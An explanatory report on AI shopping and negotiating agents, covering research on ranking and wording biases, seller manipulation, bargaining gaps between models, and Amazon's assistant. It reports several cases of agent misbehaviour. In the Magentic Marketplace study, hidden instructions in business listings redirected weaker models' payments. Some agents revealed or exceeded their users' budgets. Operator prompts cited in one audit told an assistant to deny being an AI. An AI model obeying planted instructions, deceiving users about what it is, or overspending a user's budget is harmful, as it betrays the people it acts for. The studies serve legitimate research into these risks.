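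Advertising can also reach an agent through the tools it calls, such as a product search run by another company. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer tools to agents and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). The true share could be higher, because many other servers require a login. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination, so an agent that encounters such ads will usually have little basis for warning its user. Adding an intention to buy to a query changed many of the ads the tools returned but not how the tools labelled them.

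### What operators actually do

None of these experiments shows that a commercial operator tells its agent to favour sponsors. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and an audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that the ads appeared below the answer, separate from its text. Ads placed this way are much closer to conventional advertising than to the persuasive chatbot in the eBook experiment.

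Some operators write instructions that work against their users. Examples in *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts from 88 AI products, include an instruction never to admit to being an AI and another to "cleverly steer the conversation" somewhere the user had not asked to go. Neither involves a sponsor, but both show that operators may put their own aims in text that users were not expected to read.

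An outsider who can't see a service's system prompt has to judge the service by its answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries gave to product questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the search summaries. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

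This variation makes a small bias hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot normally recommends one brand of headphones in 40% of its answers, and a secret payment raises that to 50%. A shopper who asks once has no way to tell, and a researcher would need roughly 390 answers from before the payment and 390 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The researcher would also have to rule out ordinary causes, such as a price cut or a new version of the model.

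## Controlled shopping tests: what agents pick and how it can be exploited

Because bias is hard to detect in commercial chatbots, several research teams have built their own stores, where they control everything the agent sees and can repeat a purchase thousands of times. Nobody in these tests tells the agent to favour a seller, so any distortion comes from the model's biases or from stores and sellers that exploit them.

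### A store that shuffles its shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES. An agent shopping for toothpaste sees a page with eight products in two rows and picks one. For the next trial, the program shuffles the positions, changes the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigns three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the store's own endorsement) and a scarcity tag. On a real site, the endorsed product is often a good one, so its sales are weak evidence of the tag's effect. Because ACES assigns the tag at random, any extra sales must come from the tag itself.

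The researchers showed each AI model nearly 4,000 of these pages and fitted a logit model to its choices, with a separate term for anything else about a product, such as its brand. The weights below are for three AI models from 2025, and the table applies them to a product the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
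| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Scarcity tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price doubled | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. They responded to price much as human shoppers do when choosing between brands, but their response to ratings was sometimes extreme. GPT-4.1 would be as likely to buy a $33 product with 4.5 stars as an otherwise identical $20 product with 4.4. Few users would want to pay $13 more for a 0.1-star difference, which rounding alone could produce.

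Position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top row 77% of the time. A product that it picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17%.

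The "Sponsored" tag made the agents slightly less likely to buy a product, whereas in the flight tests an operator's instruction made models promote the sponsor. But sellers usually pay for a better position as well as the tag. If a payment moved a product from the second row to the first and added the tag, these weights imply that its share would rise from 10% to about 23% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 21% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Advertising could therefore still be worthwhile even when the tag itself makes an agent less likely to buy.

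Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list in text, the form in which a store might send its catalogue to an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce this effect. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the store's endorsement, but some of the position effect remained.

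Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues revised the study in December 2025. In their poster for the newer version, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, they report the same general pattern. Newer agents did better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but a product's position still strongly affected their choices, in ways that varied by model.

### Different models, different bestsellers

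ACES also measured each product's market share, which is how often an agent picked it when only the positions changed. The agents often bought mostly a few products and never bought some others. The products picked most differed between models, and updating a model could change them even when the store stayed the same.

The weights in the table help explain why. Suppose a store sells two kettles that differ only in price and rating. One costs $20 and has 4.4 stars, and the other costs $30 and has 4.5 stars. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the $30 kettle 46% of the time, GPT-4.1 54% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41%. If a popular assistant switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-4.1, the $30 kettle's share of its purchases would rise by 13 percentage points.

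Latent Space, a technology publication, asked more recent models for recommendations in 161 product categories, and every model had the same first choice in 28 of them. The models also tended to recommend their own maker's products. When asked for a coding agent, Anthropic's models recommended Claude Code and OpenAI's recommended Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude.

### What a seller gains by rewriting a listing

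A seller can study these habits and tailor product descriptions to them. Allouah and colleagues had a buying agent shop 200 times from the same eight products, then randomly chose one of the products that had sold. A second model, acting for the seller, received the page and each product's market share. It rewrote the chosen product's description, having been instructed not to invent features. The buying agent then shopped 200 more times, with the products' positions shuffled exactly as before.

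The new description raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but about a quarter raised market share. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each seller in the test had only one attempt. A real seller could try dozens of descriptions overnight and keep the best, though its rivals could do the same.

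In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money the wording is worth, which a change in market share does not show. They offered an agent two products with the same features, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The table shows how much more that product cost at that point, using headphones as the example.

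| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None | None |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | None |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other listing: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 7.6% | None |

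Some of these premiums may be reasonable, because popularity and expert advice can be evidence of quality. GPT-4o gave almost no weight to audio experts who recommended a coffee machine. The premium in the last row is harder to defend, because both sentences describe the same return rate. GPT-4o still accepted a 22% higher price for the positively worded one, or about $29 more on a $130 pair of headphones.

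In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, first place was worth at most 3.2% to models that took price into account, far less than the top row was worth to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 in ACES. The audit compared two products that were identical except for price, so the cheaper one was plainly better, while ACES offered eight different products with no obvious winner. Position seems to matter most when the agent has no clear reason to prefer one product, which is common in real shopping.

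The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the sentences. The audit used only 12 product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines, and rewording the agent's task moved some results by up to 8 points. The models it tested were also fairly old for an audit released in October 2026. Jev, a newer kind of model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text, resisted most of the sentences but still accepted a 15% premium for a claim of 100,000 customers.

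### When businesses have agents too

Unlike ACES, where product listings can't respond to the shopping agent, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with agents on both sides. The team, mostly from Microsoft, gave each customer an assistant agent and each business a service agent. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. It doesn't know at first which business can meet the request, and the business's agent doesn't know the customer's budget.

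The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers scored each purchase with

U = V × F - P

where P is the price and V is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V was twice the average price of the requested items. If someone wants an $11 plate of flautas at a place with live music, V is $22. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant with live music gives the customer a gain of $12. Buying it for $10 at one without music counts as a loss of $10.

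When a perfect search gave them the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain the market allowed. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still when shown more results. As the number of results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, the customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and only 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted just a few businesses, however many they could see.

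Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents' haste was part of the problem. Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. The researchers estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of contractors' first proposals and 13% of third ones, a smaller advantage but still large enough to reward a business for speed over quality.

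Accepting the first good offer makes sense if waiting hurts the customer and later offers are unlikely to be better. Here the formula included no penalty for waiting, so an agent gained nothing by paying before it compared prices, and it could end up with a worse deal. A business could exploit this by using a faster computer to get its offer in first and charging slightly more.

The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of each business's position in the list. In ACES, though, position strongly affected GPT-4.1's choices, so a model that passes a test in one setting may fail in another.

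The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. They compared an honest description with five tactics:

- false credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- invented praise from thousands of customers
- warnings that nearby restaurants cause food poisoning
- a hidden instruction to always choose this business
- a fake emergency message claiming that its rivals were under investigation

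Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the fake emergency worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the cheating business. The stronger models were better at rejecting lies, but they still rushed to accept the first offer, a habit that businesses can exploit without lying.

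### When a store and its sellers both learn

Sellers control the wording of their listings, and the platform decides which listings appear at the top. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated what happens when both adapt to a biased agent by repeating whatever has earned them money. Collusion usually means that competing firms keep prices high together. Affonso calls this version vertical because the platform and its sellers have different roles in the market, and tacit because they never communicate.

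The market has one platform, six sellers and one buying agent. Each product has a quality q, from 0.20 to 0.90, and a price p, from 0.32 to 0.49. The consumer gains q - p from a purchase. The highest-quality product is the most expensive but still gives the largest gain, 0.41. Buying the lowest-quality one leaves the consumer 0.12 worse off.

1. The platform chooses a bid weight w, from 0 to 1. It also decides who gets a badge and whether to show a decoy, a poor option that makes another product look better.
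2. Each seller chooses how aggressively to write its listing for the agent, from 0 to 3, and makes a bid b of 0, 1 or 2 for a better position.
3. The platform ranks the products by (1 - w)q + wb/2. If w is 0, only quality counts. If w is 1, only bids count.
4. The agent gives each product a score of 0.15q - 0.30p + B, where B is the total effect of its biases, and chooses using the logit formula. First place adds 1.30 to B, second or third place adds 0.90 and a badge adds 1.20. Aggressive writing adds up to 1.50, with the largest effect in first place.
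5. The winning seller earns its price minus its costs, and pays 0.30 for each point of its bid. The platform keeps half of that payment. Losing bidders pay a small charge.
6. The platform and the sellers update their estimates of which choices pay best.

Affonso ran this market for 20,000 rounds and repeated the whole simulation 100 times. The table gives the consumer's average gain near the end.

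| Who learns | Consumer's gain per purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | -27.0% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | -37.1% |

Sellers acting alone helped consumers. When the platform ranks by quality, the best product is at the top, where persuasive writing works best, so the writing pushes the agent towards a good choice. The writing does harm once the platform sells the top places, which is why Affonso describes the platform as a gatekeeper. With a fixed bid weight of 0.67 or less, the sellers' learning raised the consumer's gain by 7% to 9%, but with a bid weight of 1 it reduced the gain by 69%.

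The 37% loss depends on an agent that gives quality very little weight. Apart from its biases, the agent scores the best product only 0.054 higher than the worst, while first place alone adds 1.30. Affonso justifies this with Claude Sonnet 4's strong preference for the top row in ACES. But ratings also strongly affected the model's choices in ACES, and about a quarter of a star was enough to offset the difference between the rows. Without biases, Affonso's agent would choose almost at random and the consumer would gain about 0.14, less than under joint exploitation. The fair market works so well because the platform puts the best product first and the agent's biases lead it to pick that product.

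The payments raise further doubts about Affonso's finding that the joint harm is more than double the sum of the separate effects. In the platform-only runs, sellers never bid, so the platform earns nothing whatever it does. It has no profit to learn from, so the 27% loss that the finding relies on must come from arbitrary choices.

It is also unclear why bad sellers would pay for the top place. Sellers earn between 0.27 and 0.34 on a sale before paying for their bid. A winning bid of 2 costs 0.60, so any seller would lose money on it. A winning bid of 1 leaves the best seller with 0.04 and the three worst sellers with a loss.

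Affonso repeated the simulation with other learning methods, more sellers and weaker biases, and consumers still usually lost. When consumers overrode half of the agent's choices, the loss fell to 15%. The result is therefore less dependent on one learning method, but 37% is still not a forecast for a real market.

The broader argument doesn't depend on that number. ACES found that agents respond both to position, which the store controls, and to wording, which sellers control. Through trial and error, a store can discover that selling the top places is profitable, and sellers can discover that certain phrases work there, without either having to know why. Competition law mostly looks for agreements between firms, so it could easily miss harm that arises without one. The model also suggests that ranking is a practical target for regulators, because sellers' efforts were mostly harmless when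 the ranking was honest.

### What an agent reveals about its user

Sellers can also learn about a buyer from the buyer's agent. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent discuss wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the buyer's willingness to pay, the highest price the buyer would accept. A seller that knows this figure can charge just below it.

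In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its user but no stated budget. One user was a consultant who travelled often and wanted good noise cancellation for long flights. The researchers wrote six such profiles to suggest spending limits from $50 to $500. In the other half, the agent had only a budget, such as $200, and strict orders to keep it secret.

Agents revealed far more about the limit when they had a description than when they had a secret number. When the intended limit rose by $100, the estimate rose by $100 on average if the agent had a description, but by only $21 if it had a number. Alavi and Nozari call the cause role coherence. The agent behaves in character because that helps it choose well. An agent that represents a frequent traveller asks the questions a frequent traveller would ask, while one that represents a student treats a $40 difference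 as important.

Hiding the user's identity from the seller barely helped. Even with every mention of jobs, lifestyles, possessions and money removed from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $93 for each $100. Telling the agent to keep secrets cannot easily prevent this, because it reveals the information through what it asks about and which products it considers, without ever stating it.

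The experiment makes the leak look more accurate than it would be in practice. The $200 consultant was an invented profile that the researchers chose to suggest that budget, and a language model recognised the suggestion. A real consultant might have large debts or little interest in headphones. The estimates were also wrong by $48 on average, which is a large error if the true limit is $50. Sellers could still profit from rough guesses, because they need to be right only on average.

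Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences: putting an intermediary between the agent and the seller, having the agent rotate between different profiles, or using a service that pools many users' requests. All three make the agent's behaviour less personal, so the user may get a worse match. This trade-off matters especially for an agent like Muse, which keeps detailed notes on its user and may one day negotiate with agents that represent businesses.

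### How people compare

Human shoppers are also more likely to click on the first results, and stores put "bestseller" labels on products because the labels work. An agent with a moderate bias could still serve its user better than a search the user does when tired.

The available comparisons suggest that a product's position in a list often affects agents less than it affects people. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low ranking did less to stop them from inspecting a listing. However, they had an unusual tendency to neglect the middle of the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that position affected most models less than it affected people when both chose from randomly ordered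 lists.

Agents avoid some human errors. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a market where delegating to an agent removes a distortion in how people compare products, though firms could adjust their prices to take back some of the gain. Agents still show other human habits, even though they lack the limits of attention that might explain those habits in people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that changes to prices, ratings, order and wording shifted agents' choices predictably. Some of the same researchers also found edits to product images that swayed both models and people.

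The bigger concern is that agents' errors are more uniform than people's. A phrase that changes a model's choice can affect every user who makes a similar request, while human shoppers may react to the same phrase in different ways. A seller can also test descriptions on a copy of the model, as in the ACES study, which used 200 practice purchases, whereas testing them on people requires real customers. This uniformity has limits, because models differ, updates can undo a seller's work, and a personalized agent may weigh the same listing differently for two users.

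Some of these errors are easier to fix in software than in people. An operator could have the agent compare the products several times in different orders and choose the one it picks most often. The operator could also make the agent wait for every proposal, or for a deadline, before paying. The effect of persuasive wording is harder to remove because listings mix sales talk with useful facts, though an agent could first copy the facts into a plain table.

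More reasoning also reduced the effect of position in Wadi and Ma's tests. Position affected the final choice mainly when models reasoned little, and every model that neglected middle listings did so less when it reasoned more. But if an operator limits reasoning for free users to save on computing, their agents will be more likely to pick whatever the store puts in the best position.

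## Anthropic's Project Deal: when one side has the better agent

When a shopping agent bargains with a seller's agent, the price depends partly on which agent bargains better. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a small market in its San Francisco office in which its Claude models represented every buyer and seller. It secretly tested the effect of giving some people a weaker version of Claude. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that people represented by the weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice.

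### A market run by Claude

Claude first interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked which belongings they would sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. Participants later received the $100 as a gift card, plus their earnings and minus their spending.

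The agents traded on the company's Slack. A program gave them turns at random, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and could not consult their users. In the run whose results were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the staff then met to exchange the goods. One agent judged its user's taste well but not his needs, and bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

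Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were real, so nobody lost real money by having Haiku. Random assignment matters because people who pay for a better agent may also own better things to sell or know more about prices.

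### What the stronger model was worth

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the price differences were about 12% to 13% of the average price. Participants in the real run averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Someone who traded that much with Haiku instead of Opus would have been about $14 worse off.

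The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Another seller's lab-grown ruby fetched $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Haiku asked for $40 and came down, while Opus asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up. Opening prices also shaped the final agreement more than each side's valuation did in tests by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), reported in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*.

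Buyers with Haiku agents paid sellers with Opus agents $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That gap partly reflects which items they traded, so the $2.45 in the table is a better estimate of what buyers lost by having the weaker agent. Even that may be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The users' instructions made little difference. Some wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues, while others told it to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

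Instructions mattered more when Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition of over 180,000 negotiations between agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes won strong terms but more often failed to reach a deal. The entrants had designed and refined their prompts to win, whereas Anthropic's staff had mentioned their preferences in a short interview. Anthropic also notes that its result is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform. People who know how to instruct an agent might therefore have an advantage even if everyone used the same model.

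### Whether people noticed

After the market closed, participants rated each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

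That is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Even if 60% of users truly preferred the Opus results, a sample of 28 would usually be too small to show it. People also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so a book they really wanted could outweigh a few dollars lost on a bike.

Outside the experiment, users would be even less likely to notice that they had a weaker agent. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs, but a real seller who gets $38 for a bike never learns that a better agent could have sold it for $65. Without that comparison, users have little reason to complain or switch agents.

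The participants were also an unusual group: volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap second-hand goods with colleagues, using money from their employer. They had reasons to be polite to one another, and no professional seller was trying to exploit their agents. About 46% said they would pay for such a service, but enthusiasm among Anthropic staff is a poor guide to demand elsewhere. Anthropic also charges more for Opus than for Haiku, so it benefits commercially from evidence that the stronger model gets better deals.

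### When bargaining adds value

Suppose the bike's owner would accept $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80. A sale at any price they agree on creates $50 of value. If a better agent for the seller raises the price from $38 to $65, the seller's gain rises from $8 to $35 and the buyer's falls from $42 to $15. This moves $27 from the buyer to the seller without creating any more value. If the buyer then gets an equally good agent, the price may fall again, but they still share $50 and now both have to pay for better agents.

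Skill does add value if it saves a deal that would have failed or finds a buyer who values the item more. A clumsy agent that walks away from the bike loses the whole $50. An agent that finds another buyer who would pay $120 raises the value of the sale to $90. The extra deals Opus users made could have added value this way, but some may have replaced deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

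*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured this kind of value in simulated supply-chain negotiations. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for an ideal negotiator. After accounting for delay, the agents kept only 66.2% of the gain, while the ideal negotiator kept 96.4%. More capable models achieved more of the joint gain and were better at refusing contracts that would leave them worse off.

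Bargaining over several terms at once can also create value. A buyer who doesn't mind waiting a month for a sofa could accept slow delivery for a lower price, leaving both sides better off. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that information to make such trades. Telling agents to request something specific in return for each concession made their individual offers look more strategic but didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

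Finding the right item for each person may matter more than haggling. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each gave away a book and had an agent trade for one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat with its user, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the user's on 61% of pairs of books, versus 50% for random guesses. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. A longer interview could therefore help some users without making others worse off.

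### Retail prices and costly mistakes

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which nine models bargained over 50 electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right choice was to make no deal.

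The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weaker ones. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. As a buyer, GPT-3.5 got 3.0% from the same seller and paid about 2% more in total. As a seller, GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1 a discount of 17.4% and took in 14% less money. Its profit would have fallen by more than 14%, because the goods cost the seller the same either way. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the totals mostly reflect property and are a poor guide to the loss on a television.

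The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. A shopper who upgrades their agent may therefore gain less than a store that upgrades its own. In Project Deal, buyers and sellers gained about equally from having the stronger model, but the sellers were private individuals and the goods had no standard price.

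Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with their opponent's skill. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's article on the research, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, but whose agent bought it for $900, apparently treating the discount as a success. No model went over a budget that was at or above the retail price, so this error would mostly hurt people who could least afford it.

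Some agents with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price because the seller had raised its offer to match. Agents also bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap is automatic, because an agent that stays within a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Some weaker agents haggled too long, continuing until the 30-round limit even after the seller had named its lowest price.

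A payment system can prevent some of these losses. A card limited to $500, like the single-purchase cards Muse uses, would have blocked the $900 iPhone, but it would not stop a poor deal within the limit.

Later experiments also found large differences between models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash closed its purchases quickly, much like the agents that accepted first proposals in Magentic Marketplace, but captured only 24.3% of the available gain. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little and captured 72.6%, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models consistently got higher payoffs against weaker ones.

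### Would unequal agents widen inequality?

These gaps suggest that better agents could make rich people richer at the expense of everyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists greater inequality among the risks of a market run by agents and discusses auctions as a way to allocate resources more fairly. The argument is that stronger agents get better prices and cost more to use, so people who can afford them save money on each deal. Part of that saving comes from people with weaker agents, who may never find out.

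Subscription costs add to the effect. If a better agent costs an extra $20 a month and saves its user 2% on negotiated purchases, the user comes out ahead only by negotiating more than $1,000 of purchases a month. A wealthy household may reach that amount, but a poor one probably won't. A large store can spread the cost of its agent over thousands of customers, so many shoppers could face a stronger agent no matter how much they pay for their own.

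A weaker agent may cost a household little overall, because most shops post a fixed price, which leaves little to bargain over. If only a tenth of its spending is negotiable, a 2% disadvantage costs the household 0.2% of its total spending. The experiments don't test this, because the agents in all of them were told to bargain. Weak buyers lost about 12% in Project Deal but only 2% when both sides knew a retail price, which hints that a known price limits the loss. The models and goods differed too, so the retail price may not be the reason.

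Fixed prices protect people less in the largest deals, such as a house, a car or a salary. Losing 2% of a salary every year would matter far more than overpaying for a second-hand bike. In *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Colliander (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people over matters including prices, customer-service disputes and pay.

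The data bear most directly on the reply that cheap models will catch up. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, as a buyer and tested it against GPT-5.4 as the seller. Training raised the buyer's bargaining score from -0.27 to 0.41, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 in the same role. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), training a seller of the same size raised its deal rate from 35.5% to 82.8% and cut its rate of selling below cost from 14.8% to zero.

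So a user doesn't necessarily need the most expensive model to bargain well. But these small models were trained specifically to bargain, and a store can train its agent too. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models without such training run a simulated business and buy from suppliers, and their results still differed widely. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scored 50%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81% and Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. If both sides improve equally, the price may not change, though users still benefit when their agents stop exceeding budgets.

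Agents could also help people who bargain badly or hate bargaining. *PieArena* (2026) found that leading models negotiated as well as MBA students, based on 167 human sessions at an elite business school. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o could match people's gains but conceded readily, which a tougher opponent could exploit. But people may not choose the help that works best. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and co-authors with more than 200 participants, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control but got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

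Such help could leave everyone better off and still widen the gap between them. Suppose a shy customer would pay $20,000 for a car alone, but $19,600 with a free agent. A richer neighbour, who haggles well, would pay $19,500 alone and $19,000 with a better agent. The customer saves $400, yet the gap between their prices grows from $500 to $600. Project Deal can't show whether this happens, because nobody in it bargained without an agent. A further run in which the staff haggled for themselves would have shown whether Haiku's users did worse than they would have alone, or only worse than colleagues with Opus.

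## Amazon: its own assistant and the outside agents it blocks

Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, promotes its own shopping assistant and blocks outside agents from its store. It spent much of 2026 in court trying to keep one of them, Comet, made by the AI company Perplexity, out of its customers' accounts. Amazon says it is protecting shoppers from insecure and undisclosed software, while its critics say it is protecting its advertising and its own assistant.

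### What Amazon's assistant does

Amazon launched Rufus, a chatbot in its shopping app, in February 2024. Rufus answers questions using Amazon's catalogue, customer reviews, the questions and answers on product pages, and the web. In November 2025 Amazon gave it a memory that draws on what each customer has bought, browsed and said in earlier chats. A customer can ask it to reorder the ingredients for last week's pie without listing them. In 2026 Amazon combined Rufus with Alexa, the voice assistant in its speakers. Many households keep shopping lists and reminders in Alexa, so the combined assistant could learn what they need before they start shopping.

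Few outside agents can match this record. Muse can read an order confirmation in its user's email, but Amazon also knows which products the user viewed and rejected, and which they returned. Like any purchase log, though, the record reflects how products were positioned and advertised as well as what people like.

Some of the assistant's features clearly help the shopper. It can show how a product's price has changed over recent months, which may persuade a customer to wait. It can also buy a product automatically when the price falls to a target the customer has set. Amazon places the order using the customer's usual card and address, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel.

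A target price saves the shopper from checking every day, but it also lets the store see what they are willing to pay. Suppose a pair of headphones costs $100, a seller plans to cut the price to $70, and a thousand people have set a target of $80. If the seller knew this, it could stop at $80 and collect an extra $10 from each buyer. Nothing suggests that Amazon shares targets with sellers, but Amazon sets the prices of the goods it sells itself. The feature also tracks only Amazon's price, so the shopper would keep waiting for $80 even if another shop were already charging $75.

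Amazon's assistant can also act as an outside agent. In April 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, a feature that shows customers products from other brands' websites in the Amazon app. If a customer taps to buy one, Amazon's agent fills in their name, address and payment details at the brand's checkout. The brand then handles delivery and returns. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods this way without asking them. Amazon replied that any business could opt out.

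Amazon also sells advertising inside the assistant. One format, the sponsored prompt, is a suggested question about an advertiser's product, such as what makes a certain blender good for smoothies. A customer who taps it starts a conversation about that blender. Even if the answer is accurate, the advertiser has influenced which product the customer asks about. Advertising brought Amazon more than $68 billion in 2025, so the company has a lot of revenue to lose if shoppers stop looking at its pages.

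### Why extra sales are not the shopper's gain

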